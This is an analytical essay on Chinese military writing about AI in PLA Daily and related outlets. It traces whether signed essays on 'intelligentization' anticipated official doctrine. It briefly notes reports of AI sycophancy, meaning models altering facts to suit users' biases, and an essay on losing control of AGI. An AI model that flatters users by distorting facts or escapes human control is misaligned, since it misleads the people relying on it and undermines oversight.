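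No one seems to have taken up the invitation. The essay's English translator reports that it "did not generate a visible follow-on" and that PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The translator does not describe a systematic search, and a reply that didn't name whom it was answering would be easy to miss among several hundred essays a year. PLA Daily has continued to print warnings about AI, but they concern systems already in use. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the newspaper described models that alter the facts to suit a user's biases as a "severe threat".

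The translator also thinks it is wrong to assume that strategic thinking about AGI is absent from the highest levels in China. The essay only slightly supports this. It shows that two well-placed professors had thought about losing control of AGI and that the editors were willing to publish their concern, but it doesn't show whether the CMC shares it.

### What authors may criticize

Rong and Hu name Blainey, Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but no Chinese opponent, and neither survey identifies a PLA author who disputes another by name. Authors also cannot dispute the Party's command of the army, but they can be blunt about how badly troops perform.

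*China's Military Self-Critique* (Herczegh, 2025), written for the consultancy Geopolitical Futures, reports that PLA Daily published a long article around the beginning of November 2025 that found "profound deficiencies" in the PLA's joint operations. The article said that the PLA had failed to integrate its equipment, personnel, training and battlefield systems, and called for an overhaul to catch up with "formidable adversaries". Herczegh does not give a headline or byline, so the article could be anything from one officer's essay to a statement of the newspaper's position. She calls it an "open admission" by PLA Daily, which would be accurate only if the article stated the newspaper's position.

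Whoever wrote it, the PLA Daily article matched the leadership's own complaints. In his People's Daily article of 12 November 2025, Zhang Youxia criticized work that was detached from actual combat, duplicated or inefficient. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2025), in *PLA Watch*, were struck by how many flaws he admitted. The PLA Daily article appeared within about two weeks of Zhang's. The newspaper followed this criticism of the army's performance with a demand for more Party control, in the first part of a series on "political rectification" that announced exercises to secure the troops' ideological purity.

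Herczegh calls the article a "rare self-critique". The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026) also uses "rare" to describe a PLA Daily warning in May 2026 that personnel might not be trained well enough to operate new weapons. Such warnings are not that rare. Military Forum ran essays on "battlefield execution" on 6 February 2025 and 4 June 2026, and Jamestown's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* treats them as evidence that the PLA still sees weaknesses in its joint operations.

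Some explanations for poor performance are harder to find. Pollpeter and Kerrigan looked for articles that proposed AI as a remedy for incompetent officers and found none, although the PLA has a slogan, the "five incapables", for what some commanders cannot do. Lim argues that the PLA is interested in AI partly because Xi distrusts his commanders. Officers who agreed would have trouble publishing that argument.

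Writers usually criticise how units carry out an idea rather than the idea itself. In a signed PLA Daily commentary of 23 November 2026, Gao Congcong described an air force exercise in which the Red side lost despite much better equipment. Its individual results were respectable, but its forces repeatedly failed to support one another at the right moment, such as when jamming should have covered a manoeuvre. Gao recommends more detailed planning, aided by big data and AI, and constant training until coordination becomes "muscle memory". Gao does not ask whether the PLA's idea of war as a clash between systems might be at fault. Hu Jian did so in Military Forum in 2019, when he raised doubts about striking the nodes of an enemy's system. Hu could publish doubts about a theory of warfare as long as he did not say whose theory it was.

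## Whether the essays come before doctrine

Hu Jian expressed his doubts in 2019, while the PLA was rebuilding its operational regulations, but outsiders cannot tell whether the drafters took any notice. The same problem affects any claim that PLA Daily's theory pages give early warning of doctrine. Such a claim can mean that a concept appears in signed essays before it appears in official documents (precedence), that the essays help to shape those documents (influence), or that the leadership decides first and the essays then tell the troops what the decision means (explanation).

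To show that the essays come before doctrine, an analyst needs to know when a concept first appeared in an essay and when it first appeared in an official text. The analyst also needs to know how many of the essayists' ideas were never adopted, because with some 370 theory articles a year, a few will anticipate policy by chance. One well-known failure is *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999), a book by two PLA colonels. It drew wide attention but never entered strategy documents, according to a Wuhan University working paper, *中国军事思想中“智能化战争”概念的兴起* (Huang 2026).

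Influence is much harder to show, because it would take a memoir or drafting record that mentions the essay, an essayist who sat on the drafting group, or a phrase so unusual that the drafters could hardly have found it elsewhere. The CMC does not publish its drafts. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and expressly made no claim about the writers' influence within the PLA.

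Essays that explain an existing decision are the easiest to identify because they usually quote it. But the CMC can decide something long before it publishes anything, so an essay that seems to run ahead of policy may be following an instruction that only its author and his superiors have seen.

### From Pang Hongliang's essay to the 2022 congress

The word "intelligentization" (智能化) is a good test because its official uses are easy to date.

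| Date | Text | How the author uses the word |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Major General Wang Kebin in *China Military Science* | The latest stage of the PLA's information revolution |
| May 2015 | Defence white paper | A trend in weapons |
| 28 January 2016 | Pang Hongliang in PLA Daily | A military revolution |
| 15 August 2016 | CMC Joint Staff Department in the Party journal Qiushi | A goal for command and decision-making |
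| 18 October 2017 | Xi's report to the 19th Party congress | A process that the military should speed up |
| 24 July 2019 | Defence white paper | A form of war that is beginning to emerge |
| 2020 | National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* | A form of war, treated at length |
| 16 October 2022 | Xi's report to the 20th Party congress | A continuing aim of military modernization |

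Pang published "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn" almost 21 months before Xi called on the armed forces to speed up intelligentization. But Pang did not introduce the word. Kania (2017), in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, cites an earlier article in which General Wang Kebin described a progression from digital systems to networks to intelligentization. Wang was an insider who had run the General Staff's informatization department. The government had also used the word in its 2015 white paper, where the official English translation is "smart". Judging by his title, Pang added the larger idea that the change was a revolution, and he comes first only if that is the idea being traced.

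Pang's influence on Xi's report is harder to establish, because by October 2017 the drafters could have found the idea in many other places. Kania published her article four months before the congress, so she could not have chosen her evidence to fit Xi's speech. She cites Pang as an example of how closely the PLA had studied the American third offset strategy, which the drafters could also study for themselves. In March 2016, after Pang's essay, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and the PLA held high-level workshops on what the match meant for command. The Joint Staff Department called for intelligentized command that August. In March 2017 PLA Daily reported that Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, expected AI to bring about a profound military revolution. Xi's call would not have surprised a reader who followed all this, but the best clues came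 from the Joint Staff Department and Liu, both of whom had official responsibility for the subject.

Pang's title and the 2019 white paper both use 初现, "first appear", but this is such an ordinary way to describe something new in Chinese that it is no evidence of borrowing. The title ends with 曙光初现, "the first light appears", and the government wrote in the white paper that intelligentized warfare was 初现端倪, "showing its first signs".

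Analysts disagree about whether the concept was in Xi's 2017 report. Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote him as telling the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", whereas Takagi writes that nobody mentioned the concept at that congress. The text shows that Takagi is wrong. The Chinese phrase in the bilingual version from CSIS, an American think tank, is 加快军事智能化发展, which Pollpeter and Kerrigan translate accurately. The English version has "speed up development of intelligent military", so a search for "intelligentization" in English would miss it. Takagi may also have been misled by his own earlier article, *New Tech, New Concepts* (2022), where he wrote that the government first mentioned intelligentized warfare in 2019. Xi's 2017 phrase doesn't include the word for war, but it does name the concept Takagi says was missing.

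His mistake would change the chronology. The PLA Daily essays of 2018 were written after Xi had spoken about intelligentization, but they would look like forerunners if the leadership had taken it up only in 2019 or 2022. Xi did leave plenty of room for interpretation, because his phrase is only nine characters long, comes in the middle of a list of tasks, and is not defined. He also set goals for mechanization and informatization by 2020, but none for intelligentization.

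The gap in 2019 was shorter. Wang Ke and his two co-authors published their remark about increasingly visible intelligentized features on 20 June, and the white paper made much the same judgement less than five weeks later. Such a document presumably takes longer than that to clear, so its drafters had probably settled their line before the essay appeared. The three authors may have known that line, or they may have been repeating a view already common in the PLA.

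Lieutenant General He Lei published an essay in PLA Daily two weeks after the white paper, under a title describing intelligentized war as "not far off". Dahm noticed that articles on the subject became more frequent in official PLA media after the white paper, although he gives no count.

One of the articles he cites, from October 2019, has a title about how to integrate the mechanization, informatization and intelligentization of weapons. The integrated development of all three became official policy about a year later. The title is about how to integrate them rather than whether to, which suggests that the author took the aim as given, so the article may not count as a successful prediction. Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* translates an article by Xu Qiliang, then a CMC vice chairman, that appeared in People's Daily on 26 November 2020. Xu credited the policy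 to Xi's "keen insight" into technological and military change. A vice chairman would be very unlikely to credit a lecturer or a colonel instead, so Xu's article probably wouldn't mention an essay even if one had helped to shape the policy.

The two large surveys of essays cannot show whether the essays come before doctrine either, because neither covers essays from before Xi's 2017 speech. Takagi also has no count for 2022 to compare with his 2023 figure, so he cannot even show that the 2022 congress led authors to write more about intelligentization.

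### How informatization became doctrine

Dahm's precedent for this is informatized warfare. In the 2002 defence white paper, the government wrote that the form of war was developing towards informatization. Chinese military writers then vigorously discussed what this meant. According to Dahm, they arrived at "patterns of operations" (作战样式), or typical ways of fighting, and a "basic guiding thought" (基本指导思想) that centred on the control of information. Their debate became the foundation of PLA theory and doctrine on informatized warfare. He saw the PLA of 2019 as being in a similar position, because a white paper had named a new form of war but its content still had to be worked out.

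On this account, the leadership supplies the name and much of the content comes from the essayists, who can influence the next document by explaining the last one. This fits the vague official language of 2017 and 2019 better than the idea that the CMC follows the theorists. But Dahm names no essay from the debate after 2002, and no regulation that adopted its conclusions. His claim that the debate shaped doctrine is plausible, but it rests on his own knowledge of the PLA.

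In Huang's account, the theorists came before the doctrine. He describes a wave of publications on informatized warfare from the Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University between 2000 and 2003. In 2004 the CMC changed its strategic guidelines, which set out what kind of war to prepare for, to winning "local wars under informatized conditions". Huang says this change ratified a consensus that scholars and weapons developers had already reached. His account is compatible with Dahm's, because Dahm starts with the 2002 white paper and Huang ends with the 2004 guidelines. An essay published in 2003 came after the first text and before the second, so whether it preceded doctrine depends on which text an analyst treats as the doctrine.

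Huang also claims that theorists were two to six years ahead of official strategy in each of the changes of 1985, 1993 and 2004. His paper is a weak source for so broad a pattern. He names the wrong publisher for the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, and he concedes that he inferred the guidelines' content from secondary works because the CMC does not publish them. A head start can also mean little. The Academy of Military Sciences held seminars on the Gulf War in March 1991, and the CMC approved new guidelines in January 1993, but both were reacting to the same American victory, and changing a national strategy takes longer than holding a seminar.

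His more useful point is that theorists have other ways to reach the people who write policy. The Academy and the University do preparatory research for new guidelines, and their scholars also write internal reports and advise the CMC's Science and Technology Commission. A scholar could therefore send a detailed proposal to the drafters and publish a vaguer version in PLA Daily. The essay would resemble the official document, and might predate it by years, without having influenced anyone. The scholar's influence would have come through the proposal, which newspaper readers cannot see.

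### Teaching a decision and opening a topic

After the 2022 congress, the navy's newspaper, People's Navy, ran a series to help sailors understand intelligentized warfare and Xi's call to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College translated two of the articles in April 2024. The series is a clear case of explanation, since its purpose was to teach sailors about a speech Xi had already given. People's Navy is a different newspaper from PLA Daily, but the military also runs it for its own personnel.

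Even so, the articles do more than repeat Xi. In *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Zhang Long attacks both those who dismiss military AI and those who think it can do anything. Zhang expects future weapon systems to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model", but insists that soldiers and ordinary people will still determine who wins. The other article is more enthusiastic. In the institute director's summary, unmanned systems make operations more flexible by removing the need for command and control. Xi had told the navy to develop such forces but had not said how much to trust them, and articles in a series meant to explain his decision could still differ on that.

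PLA Daily's first article on ChatGPT, in early 2023, is a better example of an author getting ahead of official documents. OpenAI released the chatbot at the end of November 2022, six weeks after Xi's congress report, so Xi cannot have had it in mind. The author, Mao Weihao, was a lecturer at the Army Command College in Nanjing. Zhang Tong reports in the South China Morning Post (*China’s military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT*) that this was the armed forces' first public discussion of the tool. Mao suggested using it in peacetime to find valuable intelligence in the mass of internet data, and in wartime to write comprehensive battlefield reports. He also thought it could help plan cognitive warfare (operations to influence what people think). He warned of AI's general weaknesses and argued that human innovation could still give an army an advantage.

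Other authors soon took up the subject. Takagi found proposals in 2023 PLA Daily articles for using language models to generate training scenarios and to write control code for robots in weapons factories.

Mao's article shows that a lecturer at a command college could raise a new technology in PLA Daily within months of its release, without waiting for a policy on it. He was still working within existing policy, since Xi had been calling for military intelligentization since 2017 and Mao was proposing one more way to carry it out. The PLA may also have discussed ChatGPT in private before this "first public discussion." The article brought the topic to the newspaper's readers, but that did not put it on the CMC's agenda.

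### The status of *Science of Military Strategy*

Whether the essays of 2016 to 2020 came before doctrine also depends on whether the PLA now has a doctrine of intelligentized warfare. Mayer (2025) says in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that it does. He writes that the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* "codifies" AI, autonomy, big data and cognitive operations as essential to China's strategic outlook, and calls this a "decisive doctrinal turn".

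The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* is a National Defense University textbook that sets out what the university's scholars think a future commander should understand about strategy. Units are not required to fight as it describes. The Academy of Military Sciences has its own *Science of Military Strategy*, and the university published rival editions in 2015, 2017 and 2020. Two institutions could not publish competing versions of a binding regulation. The PLA's outline for joint operations, by contrast, is doctrine in the strict sense. It took effect on a trial basis in November 2020, and its text is not public.

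The textbook carries more weight than a Military Forum essay because an institution produced it and officers on their way to high command study it. When a concept moves from essays into such a book, it has become part of what the PLA teaches. But the University's scholars also write essays for PLA Daily, so the textbook and the essays may agree only because the same circle of people wrote both.

Mayer does not explain why a textbook should count as doctrine. He cites the book without page numbers and quotes only a phrase about the Party's "absolute leadership". Four years after the book came out, Bresnick found that the PLA had not released official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, or on exactly how AI fits into them. He thought the official definitions were deliberately vague. Mayer may be right if "codifies" means only that the textbook treats the concept systematically.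 On whether the PLA has adopted a doctrine, it is safer to rely on Bresnick's finding, though it covers only guidance the PLA had released. The PLA may have issued some in secret, but the textbook would not be evidence of that.

Huang's 2026 paper also describes the CMC's strategic guidelines as still centred on informatized local wars. The new edition of the official *Junyu* dictionary has certainly appeared since Bresnick wrote, but its entry for "unmanned swarm saturation attack" gives no guidance on when a brigade should launch one.

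That entry is nevertheless the closest match between an essay and an official text. In a January 2020 essay, Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen listed "autonomous swarm attrition warfare" (自主集群消耗战) among several future patterns of operations. Dahm summarizes this as coordinated saturation attacks by large numbers of unmanned systems. The essay came out more than six years before the dictionary, which is good evidence that the idea was discussed before it became official. But the match is poor evidence that the essay influenced the dictionary, because the dictionary uses a different name for the idea and, as Dahm points out, Chinese, Russian and Western militaries were all discussing such swarms by 2020.
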